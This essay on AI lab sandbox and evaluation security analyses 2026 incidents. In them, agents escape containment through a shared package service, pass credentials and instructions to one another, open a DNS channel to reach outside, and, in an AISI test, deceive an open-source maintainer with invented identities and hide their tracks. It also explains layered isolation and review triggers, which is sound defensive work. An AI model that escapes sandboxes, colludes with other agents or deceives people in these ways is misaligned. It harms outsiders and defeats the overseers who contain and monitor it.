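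A review of the platform might have done better, even without finding a zero-day. A reviewer could have listed everything a container could reach, then everything those services could reach. Artifactory would have been on the first list and the internet on the second. A reviewer who assumed that Artifactory might contain an unknown flaw would have seen that a single failure could give every container internet access.

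Reviewing the evaluation's content could also have helped. None of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no known solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. Removing them, or letting agents stop without an answer, would probably have made the agents less inclined to look for a way out, although it would not have repaired Artifactory.

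### Why one flaw exposes every experiment

A sandbox flaw on a shared platform exposes every experiment that runs there, whereas a flaw in a sandbox designed separately for one experiment would normally expose only that experiment. Many workloads at OpenAI used the same package service and the same credential for it, so a method that worked for one agent was likely to work for others.

Running many experiments also gives models more chances to find the flaw. Suppose a platform contains one exploitable flaw, each run has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it, and the lab carries out 5,000 independent runs. The chance that at least one run finds it is

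$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{5000}\approx 92\%.$$

If the runs can't communicate, two or three of them will get out on average, but if the first successful agent can leave instructions for the others, every later run may be able to get out. These numbers are invented, but something similar happened at OpenAI, because agents could also leave messages for each other in the service that had the flaws. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access without discovering the original method themselves.

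A shared platform also makes repairs faster. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable route for all of them, which would have taken much longer if every research team had built its own sandbox. But agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI had closed one route through Artifactory but left the service connected to both the containers and the internet, and the agents found another.

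Sharing a default therefore makes sense only if the lab spends much more on testing it than it would spend on any one experiment's sandbox. A lab with 1,000 experiments can afford this. If it merely gives them all the same ordinary sandbox, it saves money but makes a single failure far more serious.

### How the companies rebuilt their defaults

Anthropic's tests were already supposed to be offline, so making an offline sandbox the default would not have fixed much. The more important change is that Anthropic now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, a check aimed at the mistaken setting. The sandbox it specifies is also more restricted than before. It connects only to the service that runs the model, and the credentials for that service stay outside the sandbox, where the model can't take them.

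Blocking outbound traffic by default across a cluster stops connections even from a sandbox that a researcher has opened by accident. Anthropic had this protection on its own clusters, but it couldn't stop traffic from machines that another company operated. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are meant to close this gap.

OpenAI had a boundary that models could break, so on July 20 it required every workload on the affected research platform to run in a small virtual machine. At first it also denied all workloads outbound access. It cut off Artifactory and later removed it from the platform. This addressed the weakness that the early July repair had left.

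In its longer-term design, OpenAI assumes that a model may already have taken over a sandbox, a supporting service or a whole machine. For high-risk or untrusted code, it describes two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure, so that the second should still stop a model that defeats the first. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for workflows that need it. Other workloads need case-by-case permission to use that service. OpenAI is also restricting or replacing shared services so that none offers a way around both layers.

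Another control prevents workloads from changing their own network boundaries, because a firewall offers limited protection against a program that can get permission to open it. This control addresses the events of July 19, when agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points into OpenAI's cloud environment, potentially exposing part of its internal infrastructure.

A second layer adds less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If each layer has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If there is also a 0.5% chance that a single flaw defeats both, the total is about 0.51%, roughly 50 times higher. Before July, the package service was a shared point of failure of this kind. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the layer meant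 to detect an intrusion was not fully separate from the systems it monitored.

Both companies also use models to attack their own sandboxes. Anthropic asks testers to have the model under test first study the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then try to escape. People supervise closely, the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and the exercise runs offline, ideally inside a second sandbox. This can catch a mistaken setting, but its main use is finding unknown flaws like those in Artifactory. OpenAI also wants to test supporting services this way, because checking the sandbox alone would miss the route its agents took.

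Anthropic requires testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable. This is a sensible precaution because it gives a model less reason to try to get past the isolation boundary, but it doesn't make the boundary stronger. It is also limited, since researchers may want to include problems nobody has solved to find out whether a new model can solve them.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

Running code in a virtual machine does not guarantee isolation. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from one. Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because it has too many features to attack. Even a virtual display adds some. This is a good reason to strip virtual machines down to what an experiment needs and to add another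 layer of isolation around them, though it does not show that a virtual machine built for containment would fail as easily.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments about the wider question. One side holds that the summer's incidents were mainly failures of containment. Anthropic nearly took this view in July, when it called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the model suitable aims and behaviour. The other side holds that better containment leaves the main problem unsolved. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, which it expects to get harder as agents learn to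 reason covertly. They look for a middle ground between this community and the cybersecurity community.

Green's account gives some support to the containment view. He criticises OpenAI's security team for rebuilding the Artifactory machine without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On July 19, agents exploited a public kernel flaw to take over an underlying machine. A routine update could have prevented that part of the attack. A platform that fails because of poor maintenance isn't good evidence that a well-maintained one would fail too.

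Green also points out, in a passage quoted in Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Ordinary maintenance would not fix this. Green compares the behavior to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. An agent that follows a harmful message and passes it on could spread it in much the same way, including through email or shared documents.

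OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. A firewall that allows messages between agents can't easily distinguish a request for a missing file from an instruction to attack someone, since both are text.

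This seems to be the strongest reason to think sandboxing is not sufficient in general. If an experiment needs no contact with other runs or services, its designers can remove the channels and rely mostly on the sandbox. If it does need contact, whatever they allow through can carry instructions, and the outcome depends partly on how the model responds to them. The model's behaviour can matter a great deal. OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

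However, Anthropic's seven runs are evidence against the idea that alignment makes strong isolation less important. Those models worked alone, without a message board, and a closed connection would have stopped them whatever they believed about the simulation. Anthropic now treats secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers and wants Claude to behave properly when the others fail. This is more convincing than relying on isolation or alignment alone, because nobody has yet shown that a sandbox or a model is reliable enough by itself.

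New ways out of isolation also keep appearing. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused reinforcement learning runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to contact a remote chatbot. DNS requests look routine, and people can easily forget that they carry information out of a network. If those runs were already using OpenAI's new isolation, the episode counts against the rebuilt default.

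### What it takes to trust a default

A lab needs evidence that a default protection is on, and the best way to get it is to attempt what the protection should block, from every machine a model can use. A setting in a configuration file is not enough, and neither is a lack of reported failures, since Anthropic had no reports of its open connection for months. A script can make these attempts before each run with little effort, and prevent the run from starting if any connection succeeds.

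Evidence that a model can't break the protection is harder to get. If a model tries to escape 300 times and fails every time, its chance of success could still be as high as about 1% per attempt, the upper end of a 95% interval, assuming the attempts are independent and equally determined. In an evaluation with 10,000 runs, a 1% chance would mean about 100 escapes. The real uncertainty is larger, because agents using an exceptional amount of reasoning drove most of the OpenAI incident, and a short test may not reproduce their persistence. Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length before an evaluation of hundreds or thousands of runs.

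Since no test can rule out an unknown flaw, the platform also needs at least one further layer that doesn't depend on the first. Besides counting the layers, reviewers have to look for services, credentials and administrators that several of them share, and ask what an attacker who controlled one of these could do. Asking this about OpenAI's platform in June would have raised concerns even though nobody knew about the zero-days.

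Both cases support this kind of review most clearly. A lab has to repeat it because the platform changes. OpenAI observes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, each of which may look harmless to the person making it. A much more capable model is also a reason to repeat the review, even if nobody has changed the configuration, because the old tests showed only what earlier models could do. If an experiment runs on another organisation's machines, the review has to cover those too.

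Strong isolation hinders research. In late August, some of OpenAI's research workloads were slowly resuming under the new controls, while others were still waiting for further upgrades. OpenAI had connected Artifactory to the sandboxes because models needed software packages to do their work, and they still needed those packages after the service was removed.

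## The argument that some experiments will always need an exception

The case for keeping security review starts with experiments that the platform won't allow. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new model, told to break into a practice network, can find and adapt attack tools from the internet, but her platform blocks internet access. If the lab refuses to make an exception, it may release the model without knowing whether it has this ability. If the lab grants access to everyone who asks, the default protects very little. A person therefore has to decide which requests to allow, because the decision depends on what the experiment is for and whom it could harm, which the platform can't determine.

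This argument has several possible answers. Better infrastructure might give the researcher what she needs without the risk. The lab might refuse whatever requests are left and accept that some experiments won't run. Or someone might decide once for a whole class of experiments, so that nobody has to review each one. AISI had made that kind of decision about internet access in its hacking tests, and in July 2026 it went wrong.

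### AISI's decision to allow internet access

The test compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to reach a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, inside virtual machines that separated the models from AISI's other systems. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the classifiers that would have blocked hacking.

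On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed the records and found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public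 messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

The risk here came from the permission itself, and no default failed. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, and they had no need to, because AISI had given them the connection they used. A script that tested the network before each run would have caught Anthropic's open connection, but it would have found nothing wrong at AISI, where the connection was intended.

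Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Nine in 43 is about 21%. The 95% interval would be roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, since some agents built on what others had left.

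The test also had a fault that probably raised the rate. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But this doesn't fully explain the rate, because the agent misbehaved in some runs even when it had the instructions it needed.

AISI had not made an exception for this test, because open internet access was standard in its hacking tests. It used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

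An offline default would have prevented all 19 actions unless somebody had asked for internet access. Somebody probably would have, because AISI wanted the test to resemble a real attack. The outcome would then have depended on whether a reviewer approved the request. The reviewer would at least have had to consider whether Mythos 5, without its classifiers, should have open internet access while working on a very hard task. She might still have approved it, because such configurations were common in the field and AISI did not anticipate how far the agents would go.

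Besides realism, AISI wanted to let the agents download the tools they needed. Downloading tools requires access to much less than the whole internet, and a reviewer might have noticed this.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

A test of dangerous abilities usually needs an exception even if it runs offline, because the testers must turn off classifiers that a secure default would keep on. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk responses in ExploitGym as unsafe, so with the classifiers on, the score would have partly measured the classifiers. Running without them is standard in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The Australian guidance in *Securing AI testing environments* is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests and manage their risks.

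A failed attempt proves little about what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, because completing a task shows that the model can do at least that much. Every restriction on the model can lower that bound. For example, a model might solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks with its classifiers on and 60% with them off. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without its classifiers, and so could solve 60%. Restrictions unrelated to security can also affect results. AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability.

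A tester who needs to remove one safeguard doesn't necessarily need to remove the others, though. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold, which suggests how much the other safeguards can matter. OpenAI normally tests research models with a short, generic system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). Its public products have more detailed prompts and a production harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work.

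In preliminary experiments with the production prompt and harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could also fall to less than 1% of the baseline. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

These results do not show that a production prompt makes a hacking test safe. If a model attacked infrastructure in 20% of runs, a 100-fold reduction would still leave attacks in 0.2% of runs, or about 20 in 10,000. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery could help many others. The prompt and the harness also changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

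They also don't show that a capability test can do without its exception. A tester also needs to know how the production setup affects the score. If the model still solves as many tasks by legitimate means, the tester can keep the prompt and remove only the classifiers, which is clearly better. If the score falls as well, the prompt may be making the model give up on attacks it can carry out. A criminal with stolen weights would write his own prompt, so the lab would still need some runs without the official one.

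AISI could probably have made its test safer without affecting the measurement much. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to keep their attacks off the open internet, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Telling the agents to leave real people alone would not have made them worse at attacking the practice network, so there was no good reason to omit the instruction, even though it might not have been enough.

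### What refusing an experiment costs

A lab that refuses an experiment loses whatever it would have learned. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that security specialists were debating in August 2026 whether test sandboxes should have controlled internet access. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argued that a test must come "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He has a stake in the debate, since Irregular builds such tests and its environments were the ones that left Anthropic's models online. But he is right that real attackers can look up documentation, download tools and register accounts, and a test that excludes all of this may miss something the model can do.

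AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and announced about two months later, on October 1, that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had earlier found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, so two months is long enough for its picture of the most capable models to become noticeably outdated.

During the pause, AISI could still use simulations to study much the same behaviour that had caused the July incident, without involving any real maintainers. On September 28, it published a new evaluation showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

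Refusing an experiment is therefore a serious loss mainly when the experiment has no good substitute. If a researcher can get nearly the same answer from a simulation, the lab loses some realism and perhaps a few weeks of work. If no other experiment can answer the question, the lab may have to guess what a model can do when deciding whether to release it.

### What people do when nobody offers an exception

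Refusing an exception may also be less safe than it looks if researchers run the experiment anyway. The most relevant evidence comes from studies of other workplaces.

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. The employees weighed the burden of following a rule against the benefits to themselves and the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people have a limited willingness to put up with such burdens, which works like a budget. Each demanding rule uses up some of it, and once it runs out, people become much more likely to ignore rules, including sensible ones. A researcher who has spent two weeks trying to get a harmless software package onto an offline machine might then become careless about something more important, such as where she stores a password.

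Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. They found that some employees cared about security but thought they couldn't follow the official policy and still do their jobs. Previous research had mostly overlooked this group by assuming that people either comply with a rule or don't. These employees made up their own protections, usually without the security team's knowledge. The protections could be weaker than the official policy, but they were the best compromise the employees could find. Kirlappos and colleagues argued that companies should learn from these practices instead of trying to eliminate them.

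At an AI lab, a researcher who can't get internet access might rent a cloud machine, set up her own firewall, and delete the machine afterward. Even if she is careful, the lab's monitoring doesn't cover her machine, nobody else has checked the firewall, and the lab's claim that every experiment runs on its platform is now false.

Interviews can show that people reason this way, but 17 or even 118 interviews can't establish how often it happens across workplaces. Later work using other methods has produced similar findings. For *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014) surveyed 539 employees. Those who felt more stress from burdensome, complex or unclear requirements were more ready to justify violations to themselves, and this readiness was associated with greater susceptibility to committing them. The survey can't prove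 that the requirements caused the violations.

For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith, Blythe and colleagues shadowed clinicians in hospitals, and interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers. They found dozens of ways that staff got around the rules. For example, staff put styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they stepped away from a computer.

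It is unclear how well this applies to AI labs. Researchers may feel less pressure than nurses to break the rule, because they can often choose a different experiment, whereas a nurse can't postpone a patient. But researchers are probably much better at building workarounds. The lab can make workarounds harder by keeping the weights of unreleased models on its platform. It would also have to restrict where requests come from, because anyone who can send a model requests from outside could still run the model's commands on their own machine.

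These studies are a good reason to give people a legitimate way to get an exception, but they don't show that it must be a security review. Letting researchers grant their own exceptions, as Hawk does, would relieve the same pressure. A review that takes three months could create nearly as much pressure as a ban.

### How often the need arises

Even a small share of unusual experiments adds up. Suppose each experiment has a 1% chance of needing something the default forbids, and the experiments are independent. The chance that none of 1,000 experiments needs it is

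$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004,$$

or about 0.004%. On average, ten of them will.

The 1% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share needing an exception | Average number in 1,000 experiments | Chance that none of the 1,000 needs one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

In the last row, a lab running 1,000 experiments a week would get about five requests a year. Most weeks would pass without one, but the chance of a whole year without one would be about 0.6%. The lab therefore needs to know what to do when a request arrives, even if it doesn't need a full-time reviewer.

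The assumption of independence is doubtful, because experiments in the same project tend to need the same things. Suppose instead that the 1,000 experiments belong to 20 projects of 50 experiments each, and each project has a 1% chance of needing an exception for all of its experiments. An average of ten experiments in 1,000 still need an exception, but the chance that no experiment needs one rises to $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. When a project does need an exception, one decision might cover all 50 experiments, and it might be worth changing the platform so that they no longer need one.

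### Building exceptions into the platform

The best reply to the argument for exceptions is that frequent requests for the same exception point to a missing feature. Google made its database rules tolerable by giving programmers a safe way to do nearly everything they wanted. A lab could do the same for experiments. If researchers keep asking for internet access because their models need to read documentation, the lab can save a copy of the relevant pages and make it available in the sandboxes. The model can then look things up without being able to send messages to strangers. Likewise, a stored collection of approved software could have met AISI's need to let its agents download tools.

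However, a cache has to be a real copy of internet content. Before its July incident, OpenAI had a service called WebCache that gave some experiments access to internet content under central controls. On May 26, agents used it to write to outside sites. They found six Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed publicly, used them to create a repository, and published a small program that could pass on requests to other websites. Within an hour of their first write, they were using the program to send a search to Google. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

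A service that answers only from stored pages gives a model no obvious way to contact anyone outside. If the service fetches live pages on request, the model can hide a message in the address it asks for. If the service also forwards requests to create or change things, it is almost an internet connection. OpenAI now allows live fetching only case by case, and not for high-risk work, so someone still has to approve exceptions even for this substitute for the internet.

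Simulated people can replace real ones in some tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's incident in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The simulations therefore reproduced the important behaviour without targeting real people.

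But the researchers knew what to include because the incident had already happened. Someone designing a simulated internet in June might not have thought to add a maintainer for the model to deceive. Bad behaviour in a simulation is also stronger evidence than good behaviour, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

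A lab's platform could also offer a mode for hacking tests in which turning off the classifiers automatically cuts off the internet, moves the run to separate machines and starts closer monitoring. Once someone had designed and approved this mode, researchers could use it without getting approval for each test. This seems a convincing reply to the claim that every capability test needs its own review.

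AISI's incident shows how such a mode can fail. Like the mode, AISI's standing permission covered a whole class of tests, and nobody reconsidered it in time. It was also worse designed, because it removed the classifiers and gave the agents internet access at the same time, without monitoring built to watch them as they ran. A lab that replaces individual decisions with a standard mode has to review the mode again when models become more capable.

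With enough work, a platform could support most experiments that would otherwise need an exception, even some that seem to require removing a protection. For example, researchers can test whether a model can escape from a sandbox by putting that sandbox inside a second one. Some experiments will probably still need an exception. Engineers need time to build each feature, and the first researcher who needs it will usually ask before it exists. Some requests also depend on facts that the platform can't verify. For example, a lab may say that a bank has agreed to let its model attack a copy of the bank's website that the bank hosts itself. The platform can restrict the connection to that one address, but it can't check whether the bank really agreed, or whether the agreement covers this model.

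### Forbidding what remains

A lab could simply refuse every experiment that its platform can't accommodate. For some protections, this is a defensible answer.

Open internet access for a hacking test is the clearest example. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in AISI's research. AISI can accept risks to its own systems, but accepting them on behalf of strangers who don't know about the test is harder to justify. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Taken literally, that seems to rule out giving such a model open internet access, since no sandbox can control what it does to the people it reaches online.

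AISI says that people must actively justify a decision to allow internet access, so it could still grant some. OpenAI is stricter and limits its high-risk experiments to the cached service. A large AI company has therefore chosen to do without whatever it could learn only by connecting these experiments to the live internet. One advantage of such a ban is that a researcher with a deadline can't persuade anyone to make an exception.

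The same answer works badly for classifiers. A lab that never turned them off would have only a vague idea of what a thief could do with its model, and might protect the weights less carefully than it should. Testing the unrestricted model offline gives the lab valuable information and puts far fewer outsiders at risk than testing it online. This alone makes a ban on all exceptions too broad. A ban would also leave people with unusual but legitimate needs no official way to meet them, and the workplace studies suggest that some would improvise.

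A lab can thus defend a complete ban where a failure would hurt outsiders or could not be undone, and where a substitute answers most of the question. For other protections, it needs a way to grant exceptions, which leaves open who should grant them. On Hawk, the researcher herself can decide to open internet access, although she has the most to gain from the result and other people may bear much of the risk. That imbalance is a good reason to involve a second person when an experiment could harm someone outside the lab, but a weak one when the worst likely outcome is that she loses her own data.

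## Deciding which experiments need review

A lab can let researchers start most experiments without asking anyone, as long as they stay within the secure defaults, and send only certain kinds to a reviewer. It then needs a rule for recognising those kinds. If the rule is too narrow, some dangerous experiments will start without review, and if it is too broad, reviewers will again have to read almost everything.

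Biologists have used rules like this for nearly 50 years, and the US government is now rewriting them.

### How biologists sort experiments

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US agency that funds biomedical research, publishes guidelines for experiments with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, roughly DNA and RNA that people have spliced together or made. An institution that receives NIH support for any of this work must follow the guidelines in all such work, including projects NIH doesn't pay for, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. Each institution has a local biosafety committee.

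Training slides from the University of Oregon describe six categories of experiment, with stricter review for the riskier ones. In their current form, the categories work roughly like this:

| Category | What the researcher needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Approval from NIH's director and the committee before starting | Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need against it |
| III-B | Approval from NIH and the committee before starting | Cloning genes for extremely lethal toxins |
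| III-C | The committee's approval before treating anyone | Putting modified genes into human participants |
| III-D | The committee's approval before starting | Using genetic material from disease-causing microbes |
| III-E | Notice to the committee on starting | Creating modified mice that need only basic containment |
| III-F | Nothing under the guidelines | Buying such mice from another laboratory |

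The category often depends on containment. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, from BSL-1, which is little more than a normal teaching laboratory, to BSL-4, where researchers handle the deadliest microbes in sealed suits or cabinets. A researcher who wants to create modified mice needs approval first if the mice require BSL-2 or higher, but can start on the day she notifies the committee if BSL-1 is enough.

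Microbes have a similar scale of four risk groups. Modifying a Risk Group 3 microbe normally requires BSL-3 and the committee's approval, while work that requires only notice to the committee usually takes place at BSL-1. Experiments exempt from review still need suitable containment, and the University of Richmond's committee checks their biosafety level, according to the university's *NIH section III designations*.

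The notice category could be useful to AI labs because the researcher loses no time and the committee can still step in if she has misjudged the category. But it only suits experiments that would take a while to cause harm. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet less than two days after the company rebuilt its package service, so a notice left unread over a weekend could have come too late.

In biosafety, the nearest equivalent of an exception is permission to work at a lower biosafety level than usual, perhaps because the researcher has weakened the microbe. A local committee currently needs NIH's approval to grant this permission for each project, according to a comparison of current and proposed rules that NIH (2026) published in August.

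### What NIH wants to change

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy to replace the guidelines. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The existing categories apply until the policy takes effect, which would be six months after NIH publishes a final version.

The current guidelines cover experiments based on the technique used, which is a poor guide to danger. They cover adding a harmless gene to a mouse but do not always cover growing a natural virus that causes severe disease, although other rules may apply. The draft would also cover toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can spread and damage the brain) and natural microbes that cause human disease. An AI lab would repeat the current guidelines' mistake if it reviewed everything called a hacking test and ignored training on spreadsheets.

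Another fault is that the full committee has to handle every approval, however routine. The draft would let one member or a small group approve lower-risk work and refer doubtful cases to the rest of the committee. This would add a step for some researchers, although NIH presents it as removing red tape. Researchers who create mice that need only BSL-1 containment now just have to notify the committee. Under the draft, a committee member would have to approve the work first.

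Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, asks whether comparable biological risks receive comparable oversight wherever they occur. NIH's draft rules don't ensure this because, like the existing rules, they bind institutions through the funding they receive. A private company that takes none can do the same experiment without following them.

The proposed rule for lowering containment seems the most useful part for AI labs. NIH would decide the first request to lower containment for a dangerous microbe and publish its decision. Local committees could approve later requests of the same kind, as well as requests involving microbes in the less dangerous Risk Group 2. An AI lab could likewise send the first exception of each kind to senior staff and let a team lead handle repeats, provided the model hadn't become much more capable since.

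The draft also has a sensible rule for unlisted microbes. Researchers can't assume that a microbe belongs in Risk Group 1 just because it isn't on the list for Groups 2 to 4. If the microbe is newly discovered, artificial or able to jump from animals to people, and the standard handbook gives no classification, NIH has to set its containment level before work starts.

### Three questions for a quick decision

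NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has written a much shorter test for organisations that fund biology. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* first separates out research done entirely on computers. For everything else, the funder asks whether the proposal involves:

1. a pathogen that could cause an epidemic or pandemic;
2. changing a biological agent in a way that could make it cause large-scale harm;
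3. an agent whose ability to spread widely or cause severe harm is unknown.

If every answer is no, the funder applies its normal safety checks. If any answer is yes, the proposal gets a detailed assessment, in which the researchers must show, among other things, that no safer research could achieve the same public health benefit. A proposal to study a newly discovered bat virus would get this assessment even though the virus might be harmless.

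An AI lab could ask similar questions. Is the model known to be capable of serious harm? Will the experiment make it more dangerous, by training it or removing a safeguard? Are the model's relevant abilities unknown? The third question matters most, because without it a lab could avoid review by not testing its model.

### Four possible triggers

A trigger is a fact about an experiment that sends it to review. The main candidates are the model's capability, the removal of safeguards, a request for access to something outside the default, and the subject of the experiment. The incidents of 2026 show how differently they behave:

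| Trigger | AISI's test with open internet access | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | OpenAI's spreadsheet task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes | Probably for Mythos 5, less clearly for older models | Only with a low threshold |
| Safeguards removed | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Access requested | Yes, if someone had to request it | No | No |
| Subject | Yes | Yes | No |

A capability threshold is the criterion most likely to cover the spreadsheet task, because it applies whatever the model is working on. For the same reason, it can send far too many experiments to review. Researchers usually want to study the newest model, so much of a lab's work may involve a model above the threshold.

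Capability works better as a trigger for controls that the platform can apply automatically. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so nobody has to decide whether a particular run deserves monitoring.

Removing safeguards can trigger a review, and the removal is easy to detect if it requires changing a setting. This trigger covers most hacking tests, including offline ones that put few outsiders at risk. However, it can miss a model that never had safeguards, such as an early training version that hasn't yet learned to refuse harmful requests.

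Of the possible triggers for review, a request for access is the most clearly linked to harming outsiders. It should cover requests for credentials, new tools and other people's machines as well as the internet, since each gives a model more to act on. But this trigger misses access that nobody requests. In the Anthropic case, both companies thought the internet connection was closed, and in the OpenAI case, the package service was part of the normal setup.

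An experiment's subject is the only trigger likely to pick out a run that trains a model in an ordinary offline sandbox to deceive its monitors. It is also the hardest trigger to automate, because a platform can record which model and network settings an experiment uses, but identifying the subject requires the researcher's description or someone to read the task.

Combining triggers can make the number of reviews manageable. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 experiments a week. Of these, 40% use a model above the capability threshold, 10% have safeguards removed, 5% request extra access and 2% have a restricted subject, such as training deception. If these properties are independent and a review takes two hours, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

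| Experiments sent to review | Reviews a week | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any with at least one of the four properties | 497 | 25 |
| Any with at least one property other than capability | 162 | 8 |
| Those with a restricted subject, plus those requesting access with a highly capable model or without safeguards | 43 | 2 |

The percentages are invented, and treating the properties as independent is unrealistic, because a hacking test tends to have several of them at once. This overlap would lower the first two totals and raise the third. Even so, the narrow rule would probably need far fewer reviewers than the broadest one.

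If hacking counts as a restricted subject, the narrow rule would have required review of both AISI's and Anthropic's tests. If it doesn't, the rule would have covered only AISI's test, and only if AISI had required testers to request internet access. Either way, it would have missed the spreadsheet task. A rule broad enough to include that task would require review of almost every training run, and a reviewer would probably have found nothing wrong with the task anyway. A lab should therefore choose triggers for problems that a reviewer could spot in a research plan.

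### Triggers that AI companies use

After its July incident, OpenAI chose which work to hold back based on both capability and subject. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that many workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, because its models were approaching or reaching "critical" thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

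Anthropic's rules for outside testers apply only when a model is unreleased and its cyber safeguards are reduced. Both conditions are easy to check, which makes the rules hard to misunderstand. However, release status is a rough substitute for capability, since releasing a model doesn't make it less capable.

### Where the biosafety comparison breaks down

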